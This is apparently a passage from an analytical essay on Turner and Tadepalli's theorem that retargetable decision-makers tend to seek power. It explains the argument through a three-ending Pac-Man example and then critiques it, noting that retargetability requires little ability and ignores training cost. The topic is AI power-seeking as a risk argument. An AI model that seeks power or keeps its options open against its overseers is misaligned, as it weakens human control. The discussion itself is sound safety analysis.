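A single figure can't capture whether redirecting a pretrained network is feasible, because that depends on the target, the resources available and the alternative used for comparison. In the shed example, the motor is out of reach with fewer than 50,000 examples, with or without the pretrained network, and with more than 400,000 it can be reached without pretraining. The pretrained network makes a difference only between those two thresholds, which an estimate of its general power doesn't provide.

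Turner and Tadepalli make a formal argument about risk in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$, if a single reshuffling of its settings turns every setting that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$. The settings might be the rewards used to train an agent.

Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings, in which the player dies to a nearby ghost, survives and reaches a cherry, or survives and reaches an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, which gives six settings. An agent that picks the most valuable ending dies in two of them and survives in four. For each setting that leads to death, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's produces one that leads to survival. In general,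 if $n$ different reshuffles each turn every setting that favors $A$ into one that favors $B$, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favor $B$ as favor $A$. Since staying alive keeps more options open than dying, they conclude that retargetable procedures tend to seek power.

Retargetability does not measure ability, because its definition requires very little. A procedure that picks an ending at random qualifies, since it already favors the larger set. So does one that chooses death when a number from 1 to 6 is 1 and survival otherwise. Only something like an agent that always picks the ghost fails.

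The theorem also ignores how much training each setting takes, so a setting that needs a million times as much training as another counts the same. Each setting is a separate training run, and the theorem compares these runs rather than changing the goal of an agent that is already trained. The amount of training matters only through what a given training process manages to learn. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, an algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards in Turner and Tadepalli's example can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli expect stronger algorithms to be more retargetable, but label this as speculation.

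High redirection costs can still weaken their conclusion. If the apple lies so deep in the maze that training never finds it, the agent takes whichever of the ghost and the cherry has the higher value, which is the ghost in three of the six settings and the cherry in the other three.
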